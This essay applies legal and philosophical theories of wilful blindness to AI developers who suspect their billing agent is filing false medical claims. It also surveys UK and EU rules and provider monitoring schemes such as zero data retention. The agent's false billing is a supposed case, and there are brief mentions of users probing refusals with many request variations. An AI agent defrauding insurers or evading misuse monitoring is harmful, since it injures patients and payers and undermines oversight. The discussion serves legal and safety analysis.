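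The same thought suggests a test for everyone else: would the person still have gone ahead if they had known? If so, their ignorance made no difference to what they did, and it is hard to see why it should reduce their blame. Alan Michaels, another legal theorist, has defended a test of this kind. Under this test, a person's motive for not looking is evidence of what they would have done. Someone who avoids looking to prepare a defence probably intends to go ahead whatever the truth is, whereas someone who was too lazy to check might well have stopped if they had found out.

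Sarch objects that what a person would have done in other circumstances didn't cause what they actually did. He gives the example of Joe, who gets so irrationally angry at Smokey the Bear signs about forest fires that he would leave his campfire burning on purpose if he saw one. Joe knows this, so he stares at his GPS as he drives into the park and sees no signs. After a large barbecue he forgets to put out the fire, and it spreads. He would have caused the fire deliberately if he had seen a sign, but that doesn't make him an arsonist.

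The philosopher Jan Willem Wieland replies that the test should ask about the burning fire rather than the sign. If Joe had noticed that his fire was still burning, he would have put it out. Wieland also denies that the test punishes people for their character, because he reads the hypothetical question as a way to find out which motive a person acted on. But he concedes that a modified example succeeds. Suppose that any thought of campfire safety would have enraged Joe so much that he burned down the park. He would then have burned it down even if he had remembered his campfire, but in fact he only forgot.

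For a company, the more worrying mistakes are those where the counterfactual test is too lenient. C may be avoiding legal notice because proof of false billing would force it to switch the agent off, since its lawyers would tell it that carrying on had become an obvious crime. C would therefore have stopped if it had known, so under that test it counts as less culpable than a company that would have carried on. But C needed its ignorance to keep earning from the agent, which hardly seems a reason for leniency. One could answer that C is really a fox, but a fox aims to do wrong, and C may sincerely hope that the complaints are mistaken.

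### The lawyer, the doctor and the courier

These views may be mistaken in focusing on the agent's state of mind instead of asking whether not looking was justified. Hellman (2009) takes up the question of justification in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*. She assumes that the classic drug courier is culpable and compares him with a criminal defence lawyer who suspects a client of perjury, and with a doctor who treats pain and suspects a patient of lying about hers.

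Hellman argues that the lawyer and the doctor are both justified in cultivating their ignorance. The doctor might be justified because she has no direct way to measure pain, and if she interrogates every patient as a possible drug dealer, some people who are suffering will go without treatment. American prosecutors have nonetheless charged doctors with drug trafficking for being willfully blind to patients who resold their drugs.

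Hellman thinks that Husak and Callender's definition can't separate these professionals from the courier. The lawyer could get into serious trouble for knowingly presenting false testimony, so he may well want to avoid liability, which is the motive Husak and Callender regard as decisive. She also rejects the view that willful blindness is simply recklessness. Defenders of that view can answer that recklessness requires an *unjustified* risk and that the lawyer's risk is justified. Sarch notes that Hellman acknowledges they have a response.

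On Hellman's own account, contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. She asks "whether there are good reasons for the actor to choose blindness", not which reasons moved him. Suppose one lawyer avoids the truth because he believes every defendant deserves a loyal advocate, and another because he is worried about his licence. If loyalty to clients justifies the ignorance, both lawyers are justified. Strictly speaking, then, culpability on her view depends on whether good reasons for ignorance exist, and not on the actor's motive.

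The rest of criminal law gives this some support. A person who has the right to kill an attacker in self-defence doesn't lose it because he also hated the attacker. And if the test is whether a good reason exists, a court can examine the circumstances without working out what someone was thinking.

Still, it seems odd to credit someone for a reason that did not influence them. Sarch notes that, on Hellman's view, people who stayed ignorant only to have a defence might have been in circumstances that justified doing so. He leaves the dispute open in that article and words his discussion to fit either answer. In other work he argues that the legal notion of culpability should not depend on motive, which puts him closer to Hellman.

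Sarch mainly objects that her condition isn't sufficient for ignorance to be as bad as knowledge. If a reason for not looking falls just short of a justification, the ignorance is culpable on her test, but it may be only slightly so. He accepts that she has plausibly found a necessary condition, and that she may have meant only to say when ignorance is culpable at all. If so, we can use her test to show that a developer deserves some blame for refusing to look, but we would need another theory to determine how much.

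### Equally bad motives

Wieland offers a theory of how much the motive matters. He compares pairs of people, called Will and Noah, who do the same wrong. In one pair, each takes $2,000 from a stranger to carry a suitcase that contains weapons abroad. Will suspects that something is wrong but asks no questions, while Noah asks and learns what is inside.

Will might have wanted to keep a defence, or he might have been lazy, confused or unable to face the truth. Noah's motives can vary just as much. He might not care about the harm, he might tell himself that somebody needs the weapons for protection, or he might know that he is doing wrong and be too weak to refuse. Wieland thinks Sarch went wrong by examining only the ignorant person's motives. On Wieland's view, Will and Noah are equally blameworthy when their motives are equally bad.

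Wieland therefore rejects Sarch's approach of combining the blame for not looking with the blame for acting. He judges the whole conduct by how far the person would still have done wrong if doing right had been easier. Patty, the mother who moves her son's crate without opening it, would have refused to move it if checking had posed no threat to their relationship, so her motive isn't very bad. A tourist who doesn't need the money but would take it in almost any circumstances has a much worse motive. Wieland suggests comparing two people by the number of these easier situations in which each would still have done wrong.

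This lets us distinguish between developers that give the same reason. B refuses to spend $20,000 on an inspection. If it would gladly have spent $5,000, its motive is less bad than that of a company that would have refused to spend $50. A company that would refuse a free inspection is almost certainly not trying to save money.

The weak point is deciding which difficulties to imagine away. If prosecutors promised C immunity for anything it found, C might inspect the claims at once, which would suggest that its motive wasn't so bad either. Wieland accepts a similar conclusion about drug dealers, many of whom, he says, would not have committed crimes if their circumstances had been better. Most of us probably feel some sympathy for a dealer who was poor, but not for a company that was afraid of being caught. Wieland says he has no full account of what makes the right action easier, and without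 one we seem to have to judge first which difficulties deserve sympathy.

### Putting numbers on disregard

Yaffe (2018), in *The Point of Mens Rea*, tries to infer from people's choices how much they care about others. In his model, each person gives other people's interests some weight, *s*, relative to their own. An *s* of 1 means caring about others as much as about oneself, and an *s* of 0 means not caring about them at all. The lower the *s* that someone's conduct reveals, the more culpable they are.

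For example, suppose that running the billing agent for another month earns the developer $200,000 and, if the agent is billing falsely, costs patients and insurers $2 million. A developer that *knows* about the false bills will keep running the agent only if $200,000 is more than *s* times $2 million, that is, only if its *s* is below 0.10.

If a developer is 70% sure and cannot check, the expected harm is $1.4 million, so the developer's decision to carry on shows only that *s* is below about 0.143. Yaffe, like Sarch, presumes that people are as decent as their conduct allows. The reckless developer may care slightly more about others than the knowing one, and is less culpable for that reason.

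Finally, suppose that the developer could check for free and with perfect accuracy, and that it would switch the agent off if it found false bills. There is a 30% chance that the agent is honest, so checking first is worth $60,000 to the developer and puts nobody at risk. Carrying on without checking is worth $200,000 minus *s* times $1.4 million. A developer that prefers not to check must find the second option better:

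$200,000 − (*s* × $1,400,000) > $60,000

This is true only if *s* is below 0.10, the same limit as for the developer that knew. The limit doesn't depend on the 70% figure, and would still be 0.10 if the developer were only 20% sure.

The model offers an explanation of how, on the equal-culpability view, someone who takes a smaller risk can be as bad as someone who knows about the harm. The suspicious developer had a free way to avoid all the harm. It would have lost its income only if the agent was cheating people, and it preferred to leave them at risk.

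The proof also applies to exactly the people the counterfactual test would treat leniently. The developer in the proof would have stopped if it had known, and its refusal to look is bad because it was protecting its income from that discovery. The model seems more convincing on this point, at least for C.

Refusing to look is weaker evidence of disregard when checking costs money. If the check costs $20,000, looking first is worth only $40,000 to the developer, and refusing shows that *s* is below about 0.114. If the only available check costs $60,000, looking first is worth nothing to the developer, and the upper limit on *s* rises to 0.143. On these figures, refusing then shows no more disregard than ordinary recklessness does.

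Yaffe finds that refusing a check is still as bad as knowledge when the check sometimes misses real wrongdoing, but not when it sometimes raises false alarms. If our free check wrongly condemned an honest agent 10% of the time, the limit would be about 0.104. A false alarm could cost the developer income from an agent that was harming nobody, which gives it a small additional reason not to look. A developer could make this argument about a classifier that often flags honest claims, but in this example it reduces the blame only slightly.

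Sarch accepts the proof for checks that are free and perfect, but objects that it doesn't guarantee equal culpability when checking costs something, because the limit is then higher. Yaffe anticipates this objection with the case of someone who could spend $5 to investigate a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. He thinks that wanting to save such a trivial sum would not make a knowing wrongdoer less culpable. Sarch replies that, by Yaffe's equations, it would reduce culpability very slightly, though he agrees that in practice we can treat many of these cases as roughly equal.

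His more serious objection concerns motive. If the billing agent earned $400,000 a month instead of $200,000, the limit for a developer that knew about the false bills would double to 0.20. The company would then be less culpable for the same harm because it made more money. Sarch gives the example of an arsonist who knowingly burns a building with someone inside, and who would be less culpable if he did it for $2,000 than for $1,000. Criminal law mostly ignores differences in motive when deciding guilt. Someone who steals out of hatred commits the same offence as someone who steals to send a child to a better school.

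Yaffe could answer that the law is wrong to ignore motive. Sarch admits this, but he thinks Yaffe would then have to explain why the law made such a basic mistake. Yaffe could also count only benefits that the law recognises, so that an arsonist's fee counts for nothing. The arsonist's *s* would then have to be below zero, as if he would burn the building even at some cost to himself. Giving the fee a very small weight avoids that result, but then the size of the fee matters again. Sarch thinks this approach is promising but hasn't found a version that works.

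The two also disagree about whether the argument needs a duty to investigate. Yaffe says his does not, because it requires only that the person avoided checking in order to protect a benefit. Sarch answers that he means "duty" only in a weak sense, and that Yaffe's wrongdoer becomes as bad as someone who knew only by refusing to look and then acting. Sarch therefore thinks Yaffe is probably relying on a combination of the two wrongs after all.

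### A good reason ignored and a poor reason sincerely held

These views differ on two more developers, D and E. Both have the same 70% suspicion about their billing agents, refuse to check, and leave the agents running.

D could find out only by having its staff read psychotherapy notes that it has promised never to open. Suppose this promise justifies leaving the notes unread. D's managers know about the promise but don't care about it. They refuse to look so that they can tell a prosecutor they didn't know.

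E could have an auditor bound to secrecy check a sample of claims with the names removed. E's managers sincerely believe this would seriously invade patients' privacy, but they are mistaken, and the small loss doesn't justify their refusal. If they learned the agent was billing falsely, they would switch it off.

| View | D: good reason exists, acts on a bad one | E: acts sincerely on an inadequate reason |
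|---|---|---|
| Husak and Callender | Wilfully ignorant | Not wilfully ignorant, though possibly reckless |
| Luban | As bad as knowing, if it would have carried on anyway | Less bad, because it would have stopped |
| Hellman | Ignorance justified | Ignorance culpable |
| Wieland | As bad as a knower with an equally selfish motive | Less bad than that knower |
| Yaffe | Depends on what is known about its managers' thinking | Less bad than knowing |

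Hellman is the only one of the five who would clearly excuse D's ignorance and condemn E's. (Sarch's restricted thesis, which also disregards motive, gives similar results.) Hellman's verdict on D covers only the decision not to read the notes. D may still be reckless for leaving the agent on.

Wieland would judge D and E by what they would have done if checking had been easier. D would still have refused without the promise, but E would have accepted a check that it didn't regard as intrusive. He would therefore consider E the better of the two, even though D had the better reason available.

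Yaffe's model is harder to apply to D. The harm to patients from reading their notes presumably counts against looking, and D's managers know about it. If we know only their conduct, we should presume that they cared about that harm, which makes the refusal look less bad. An email showing that they cared only about deniability would defeat the presumption. E's managers benefit from overestimating the harm of the audit, because the model uses the agent's own estimates of harm.

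We could also say that a reason excuses a developer only if it is good enough and the developer acted on it. Yaffe's gloss on Hellman comes close to this. He takes her point to be about people who refrain from inquiring in order to fulfil an obligation not to inquire, which would cover the loyal lawyer but not the one worried about his licence. Neither D nor E would have a full excuse under such a rule. But it would be harder to apply than Hellman's, because we would need evidence of why the managers refused as well as of what the check would have cost.

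## The view that not looking is a separate and lesser wrong

Husak and Callender define wilful ignorance narrowly, requiring a wish to keep a defence, but even then they would not convict a wilfully ignorant person under a statute that requires knowledge. They want legislatures to write a new, less serious offence. Their main argument is about who may make criminal law, so it would hold even if not looking were as bad as knowing.

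### Stretching the word "knowingly"

Suppose that Smith and Jones each find a gem and, on the same evidence, each correctly believes that it is a diamond. Smith has no way to check. Jones has a ruby and knows that only a diamond will scratch it, but he doesn't test his gem because he would rather not know. Husak and Callender argue that if Smith doesn't know his gem is a diamond, neither does Jones, since refusing to collect evidence doesn't give Jones any more of it. They accept that some defendants knew without looking, such as a man who overhears people discussing the drugs in his suitcase. But many others only suspected, and when a court convicts them of acting knowingly, it applies a statute whose terms they don't meet.

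This breaches the principle of legality, under which the state may punish only what the law already defines as a crime. The principle rules out punishing an act just because it resembles a crime. Many theorists think a failed assassin is as culpable as a successful one, because only luck separates them, yet nobody would convict the failed assassin of homicide. On this argument, a court may not convict people of knowing possession for doing something else that it considers equally bad.

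Husak and Callender are more worried about political pressure than about fair warning, since someone who stays ignorant to keep a defence must be aware of the offence. Most of the convictions they knew of were for drug offences, and the *Jewell* court had supported its reading of "knowingly" by citing the growing menace of drug abuse. They think the word's meaning shouldn't depend on how alarming a crime is. Public anger at AI companies could put judges under similar pressure.

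Charlow (1992), in *Wilful Ignorance and Criminal Culpability*, also complained that courts routinely read wilful ignorance into statutes that require knowledge, usually without trying to justify this as statutory interpretation. Nearly thirty years later, Simons still called the doctrine's consistency with what legislatures intended a "largely unexamined assumption", though he set the question aside. North Carolina's courts reject the doctrine.

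A prosecutor could answer that the objection is weaker for recent statutes. Congress has known since *Global-Tech* at the latest how courts read "knowingly", so when it uses the word in a new law it arguably accepts that reading. But legislatures sometimes state the rule explicitly, which suggests that the word alone covers less. Minnesota's statute on environmental crimes lets prosecutors prove knowledge by showing that a person took affirmative steps to shield himself from relevant information. A federal drug law of 1988 lets owners recover a forfeited vehicle only if the offence happened without their knowledge, consent or "willful blindness".

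The US False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the federal government, goes further. Since 1986 it has defined "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether the information is true, and it requires no proof of specific intent to defraud. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that whether defendants acted knowingly depends on what they actually believed. Defendants are deliberately ignorant if they are aware of a substantial risk that a claim is false and intentionally avoid checking, and reckless if they consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it is false.

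So if the billing agent sends claims to Medicare, the staff's 70% estimate exposes A, B and C to heavy liability, whatever their reasons for not checking. Under the Act, a liable company owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,600 for each false claim. If all 400,000 monthly claims went to Medicare and 1% were false, the minimum penalties would come to about $56 million a month. A court may lower the damages to twice the losses if the company reports what it has learned within 30 days of learning it and cooperates fully, provided no proceedings have begun and it is unaware of any investigation.

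This answers the argument from legality, because Congress wrote the definition itself. It doesn't support the idea that not looking is a *lesser* wrong, because the Act holds a reckless company just as liable as one that knew.

### Who thinks it is lesser

Some critics of the wilful blindness doctrine want only a different label. Child thinks it is a mistake to call ignorance knowledge, but that similar levels of criminalisation are broadly appropriate. Robbins (1990) classifies deliberate ignorance as recklessness in *The Ostrich Instruction*, a study of the jury instruction on such ignorance, but according to Husak and Callender he also suggests that it may sometimes be more culpable than knowledge. Charlow defines wilful ignorance strictly because she wants courts to treat it as knowledge only where the two are comparably reprehensible. Simons accepts the doctrine in principle but objects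 to the way courts apply it. He compares it to "depraved heart" murder, in which extreme indifference to life makes up for the lack of an intention to kill.

Husak and Callender cautiously argue for a lesser offence. They doubt that anyone has a good enough theory of culpability to settle whether wilful ignorance is as bad as knowledge, and they expect the answer to vary with the facts. They suspect that a great many wilfully ignorant defendants are less culpable because they have minor roles. The typical one is a courier who carries drugs for a fixed fee while somebody else takes the profits. Husak and Callender can barely imagine the organisers of a drug operation being wilfully ignorant of it. They cite a proposal by the legal scholar Paul Robinson to punish participants half or two-thirds as severely as organisers and managers.

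That consideration doesn't apply well to AI. Like an organiser, the developer of the billing agent runs the agent and earns money every month it operates, but it can still be as ignorant as a courier of what is in the claims. If A, B or C deserves a lower grade, the reason must be that its staff were less than certain or that it had some decent motive for not looking, not that its role was minor.

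### Convicting of recklessness

A legislature that wants a lower grade for not looking could let prosecutors charge recklessness. Robbins recommends adding recklessness, or a specific provision on deliberate ignorance, to particular crimes. Simons sees some merit in replacing willful blindness with recklessness, but insists that the punishment should then be lower than for knowledge. For some crimes, he suggests an aggravated degree for those who knew and a lesser one for those who were reckless.

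The Model Penal Code already has a rule for crimes with such degrees. Under the text in Open Casebook's *Mens Rea*, the grade is the lowest for which the prosecution has proved the relevant mental state on any material element. A developer that files claims on purpose, while only reckless about whether they are false, would be guilty of the reckless grade. But the Code also counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. If a 70% probability is high enough, A, B and C would move back up to the knowing grade, and a legislature that wanted to keep them in the lower grade would have to drop or rewrite that provision.

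Husak and Callender object that recklessness covers too many people. Importers of legal goods from drug-producing countries must realise that somebody may have hidden drugs in a shipment. If reckless possession were a crime, they would have to spend a lot of time and money on inspections or risk conviction. Developers of general-purpose AI would face the same difficulty.

But a person is reckless only if they take an *unjustifiable* risk, and the Model Penal Code requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Keeping a billing agent running for months despite a 70% suspicion of fraud very probably meets that standard, while running a chatbot that a few users will misuse may not. The importers' predicament is more a reason to define recklessness carefully than a reason to avoid the concept.

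If the charge were recklessness, a developer's reason for not looking would matter little, because the test is whether continuing to file the claims was justified. A could have protected every patient's privacy by switching the agent off. B could have avoided the cost of the check in the same way, though it would have lost the income from the agent. Their reasons explain why they stayed uncertain but don't by themselves justify filing claims while uncertain. A judge could still consider those reasons at sentencing and treat A more leniently than C.

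### A mental state between recklessness and knowledge

Alternatively, a legislature could recognise wilful blindness as a separate mental state, with penalties lower than those for knowledge and higher than those for recklessness. Child mentions a separate mental state as one way of describing the wrong honestly, though he doesn't say that it should carry less punishment. A statute that prohibits acting "knowingly or with wilful ignorance" would not create a lower grade. Husak and Callender prefer such a statute to the recklessness reform, but object that it convicts knowing and wilfully ignorant defendants of the same offence, and so seems to treat them as equally culpable.

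A developer's reasons would matter mainly through how this wrong is defined. Charlow's definition, as Simons quotes it, requires that a person have very good information that a fact exists, almost believe it, and deliberately avoid finding out, with the conscious purpose of escaping criminal liability. Only C could meet it. Simons also considers asking whether the person had a highly culpable reason for not investigating. B might meet that test if saving $20,000 while patients and insurers lose far more is bad enough. He also mentions a rule under which believing that the fact is more likely than not would be enough, with a lower punishment than for near certainty. All three developers would meet that rule, whatever their motives.

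It isn't clear that juries could apply any of these definitions consistently. In experiments that Simons describes, some of which he worked on, ordinary people were good at telling purpose from knowledge and recklessness from negligence, but couldn't reliably tell knowledge from recklessness. With an intermediate grade, jurors would have to identify a third category between the two that people already confuse. Simons also read hundreds of recent cases and found that courts rarely define "high probability", often fail to explain how willful blindness differs from recklessness, and almost never reverse a conviction because of a faulty instruction. He wants courts to narrow the doctrine or, preferably, stop using it until research shows that juries can apply it fairly.

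He admits this could backfire. Courts that lost the doctrine might quietly loosen the definition of knowledge, which would make the same problems harder to see.

### Punishing the failure to inspect

Husak and Callender prefer to treat the failure to investigate as the crime. A wilfully ignorant person suspects that he may be committing an offence, so the law should require him to take reasonable steps to find out, and punish him if he doesn't. They argue that this describes his wrongdoing more accurately than convicting him of the offence he would have discovered.

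The offence Husak and Callender propose wouldn't depend on whether the suspicion was right. The existing doctrine can cover only developers whose agents really were billing falsely, while the new offence would also cover those whose agents turned out to be honest. That makes sense if the wrong is the refusal to look, but they concede that the offence would be very hard to prove against someone whose suspicion was mistaken.

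Jewell had searched part of his car. Husak and Callender are unsure whether he should also have been required to look for secret compartments, but they think a court would do better to debate that question than to debate whether his ignorance was morally equivalent to knowledge. For the billing agent, the corresponding question is whether a reasonable developer would have paid $20,000 for people to read 1,000 claims or $60,000 for the automated check.

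But they would impose the duty only on people who are wilfully ignorant in their sense, which leaves out A and B. This protects the honest importer, but it also exempts a company that doesn't look because it is miserly. A legislature worried about AI developers could drop the motive requirement and let a defendant show that its procedures were reasonable. A's promise to its patients and B's costs would then count for what they were objectively worth.

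### Rewarding the people who plan

A lower grade seems to reward people who arranged their ignorance in advance. In *United States v. Goffer*, a securities fraud case that Simons discusses, a trader told a recruit that he was "better off not knowing" where the trader's stock tips came from, so that the recruit could honestly tell the government he had no idea. If ignorance earns a lighter sentence, the recruit would benefit from following this advice. Simons quotes a federal appeals court, which said that letting "the most clever, inventive, and sophisticated wrongdoers" hide behind avoidance would be an injustice in itself.

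The billing agent example shows how strong the incentive not to look could be. Suppose again that the agent earns $200,000 a month and that the developer would switch it off if a $20,000 check revealed false bills. Looking would cost the developer $20,000 plus a 70% chance of losing $200,000, or $160,000 on average. If the penalty for not inspecting were $50,000 a month and the authorities caught half of those who didn't inspect, refusing would cost an average of only $25,000 a month, leaving aside any liability for the bills themselves. A selfish company would refuse unless the penalty exceeded $320,000 a month.

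So the objection is a good one against a small penalty. It is less damaging to a separate offence, because a company can't go to prison and a legislature may set a very large fine for a wrong it considers less serious than fraud. An offence of not inspecting may also be easier to prove. If it requires no motive, the prosecutor can show that the company didn't check what it was supposed to, without proving what its managers believed. A lighter penalty that companies expect to face could deter more of them than a heavy one that depends on an email like C's.

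The evasion argument against a lower grade is stronger when the grade applies to individuals. Someone who faces five years in prison for knowing and one year for not looking has an obvious reason to tell his staff to keep things from him.

### The UK fraud offence

Child cites Britain's "failure to prevent" offences as a more honest way to punish such conduct. The newest, in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, took effect on 1 September 2025. A large organisation commits the offence, and faces an unlimited fine, if an employee, agent, subsidiary or other person providing services on its behalf commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or its clients. "Large" means meeting two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

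The prosecution doesn't have to show that senior managers knew about the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or if it was reasonable to have none. According to government guidance, failing even to assess the risk will rarely be reasonable. The defence depends on what the organisation did and what was reasonable in its circumstances. B could therefore argue that a check was disproportionately expensive, but sincerely believing this wouldn't help its case.

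The offence would cover the billing agent's false claims only if a human being acted dishonestly, because an AI agent can't commit fraud in English law. That person could be a manager who keeps the agent running for the income. Fraud by false representation requires the person to have known that a statement was or *might be* untrue. A 70% suspicion meets that requirement, though the prosecutor must still prove dishonesty. If the medical practices are cheating, their fraud wouldn't make the developer liable, because they are its customers and don't provide services on its behalf.

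### The EU's monitoring duties

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, in proportion to the risks, whether or not anyone suspects fraud. As of December 2026, no provider has to do this yet. An amendment in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Once the duties apply, a provider without a monitoring system will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Even then, they probably won't cover the billing agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance but not filing claims on behalf of doctors.

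Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk, to track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, with the same ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

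The Act counts deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure among serious incidents, so overbilling an insurer probably does not qualify. Article 55 also does not specify how hard a provider must search. Its requirement to "keep track of" incidents is hard to meet without looking for them, but it is less specific than an order to sample a thousand conversations a month. If a duty covers only reporting, as with the American rules on child sexual abuse material, a company that finds nothing has nothing to report, which gives it more reason not to look.

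### What a specific duty does to privacy and cost

Without a statute, A and B can each argue that the disadvantages of looking outweighed the benefits. A specific duty to look settles much of that argument in advance, because the legislature has decided that looking is worth some loss of privacy and some money. Suppose a law required billing-agent developers to check a random sample of 1,000 claims every month, by any reliable method. A could pay the extra $40,000 for the automated check, which exposes no records to human readers, and B could use human readers. Neither could refuse both methods on the ground that it disagreed with the legislature about whether looking was worth the privacy loss and the money.

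Such a law also changes what A may do with the records. European data protection law allows companies to process personal data when this is necessary to meet a legal obligation, although health records need a further legal ground. A's contracts might still promise patients that nobody will look, but a contract generally can't release a company from a statutory duty, and A could change the promise before the next month's claims.

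A duty to take "reasonable" or "proportionate" steps leaves more room for argument. A small developer earning $30,000 a month from its agent could argue with some force that a $20,000 monthly check was disproportionate, and a court or regulator would have to weigh the check's costs much as Sarch does. But the developer would have to justify its choice of procedure with evidence about the available methods. A general concern for privacy or economy would probably not be enough.

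## Declining to look in order to protect users' privacy

Privacy is the most sympathetic of the three reasons because it protects people other than the developer. Developer A has promised medical practices that its staff won't read their patients' records. If its reviewers broke that promise and read 1,000 claims, of which 1% were false, they would see the diagnoses of about 990 people whose bills were correct.

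### The case for leaving the records closed

Patients tell doctors about drinking, abortions and suicidal thoughts because they expect the doctor to keep quiet. If a developer opens the records whenever it is suspicious enough, patients can rely less on that expectation, and some will leave things out. Hellman's pain doctor had a similar reason for not interrogating her patients. Patients can't rely on a promise from A to look only once, on strong evidence, because they can't see the evidence and don't know what A will count as strong next time.

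Some customers may not be allowed to let a developer's staff see their data. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies in regulated industries described strict rules on who may see privileged legal papers or drug-safety reports, and said that any human reviewer had to be one of their own people.

Data-protection law gives A some further support. European law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* says storage by the AI provider is awkward to approve under that law. In the United States, a company that handles records for a medical practice may use them only as the health privacy rules and its contract allow. But those rules treat fraud detection as one of a practice's ordinary operations, and they allow contracts that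 let the company use records to meet its own legal responsibilities. So A may have to renegotiate its contracts before it can look, which is more a reason to delay than a prohibition. Renegotiation would be a bigger obstacle if the practices themselves were cheating, since they could refuse.

Stored records can also reach people who were never meant to have them. In the *New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. The suit also compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong essay. OpenAI said the preservation order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company never had their data.

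A more strategic argument is that customers who dislike inspection can leave. Forlini (2026) writes in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that companies increasingly want guaranteed control of their data and are looking at open models. If A's customers moved to a model on their own machines, no developer could check whether that model was billing falsely. But this is a guess about what customers would do, and a developer could make the same argument against any safety measure that customers dislike.

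The main difficulty for A is that the patients whose privacy it protects may also be victims of the false bills. A bill for treatment that never happened can use up someone's insurance allowance or leave a false diagnosis in their file. It's far from obvious that these patients would choose privacy over having the fraud found. A could ask them whether they received the services billed. American state agencies that run Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, are required to have a way of doing this. Asking a patient whether she had a blood test in March exposes much less than reading her file.

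### The dispute over zero data retention

Under ZDR, OpenAI's automated systems still evaluate each interaction, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). But they can't compare it with earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation could be innocent, but together they may indicate an attack.

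Anthropic concluded that it had to keep the conversations. From 9 June 2026, it required that prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models, its most capable family, be kept for 30 days, even for organisations that had ZDR with older models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of a user who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests. By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

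Many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5, the first widely available Mythos-class model, according to DeepLearning.AI's article. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI systems on puzzles that it keeps secret, declined to run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed the questions. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic had predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and might hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". Anthropic did not apply the policy to the latest version of Opus, another of its models, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. It was apparently weighing customers' privacy against the danger of each model.

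OpenAI kept ZDR and on 19 August previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The consultancy Convective describes OpenAI's setup guide in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, and together with OpenAI's announcement it gives a fairly clear picture of the ZDR version:

1. A classifier refers an interaction for further checking, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and response and stores them for 30 days in the customer's own cloud storage. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record but no copy of it.
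3. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.
4. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity.

OpenAI can act on the alert, for example by restricting the account, but its staff can't open the conversation behind it. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the content. According to Convective, OpenAI began a phased rollout on 22 September. OpenAI's data-control documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper.

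The same documentation lists exceptions to OpenAI's privacy promise. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for specific customers, with advance written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs that its staff don't read unless the law requires it. It may also keep content that its classifiers flag, and have people read it, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September. Customers must still keep 30 days of prompts and responses, but they can do so in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that the cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans of the stored data. If the software finds a possible problem, both the customer and Anthropic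 receive an alert, but Anthropic can't see the related data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) explains that the customer's security team also gets what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The team can then look up the conversations in its own storage.

The system entered public beta in late November on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, and is still to come to Microsoft's. In the meantime, Anthropic has let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for internal business applications. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that it may withdraw this option, including in response to misuse, and that its real-time classifiers still apply. But it is hard to see how retention was essential in August if some customers could do without it in September. Anthropic could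 reply that it chose those customers and knew something about them.

In August, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia said that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case details and the provider to keep the alert (CBINEWS, *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). Anthropic's new system gives customers who adopt it an arrangement much closer to OpenAI's.

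Neither company was obviously willfully blind. OpenAI knew in general terms that its checks under ZDR could miss some serious misuse, but that is different from thinking it highly probable that a particular customer was planning an attack. It was also building a way to see more. A company that believed what OpenAI wrote in August but did not try to compare interactions would be harder to defend.

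### Analysing conversations in bulk

Developers were already studying large numbers of conversations without reading them. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic described a system in which a language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. The system groups similar summaries, and the model describes each group. The system discards groups from too few accounts or conversations, and the model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before staff see them.

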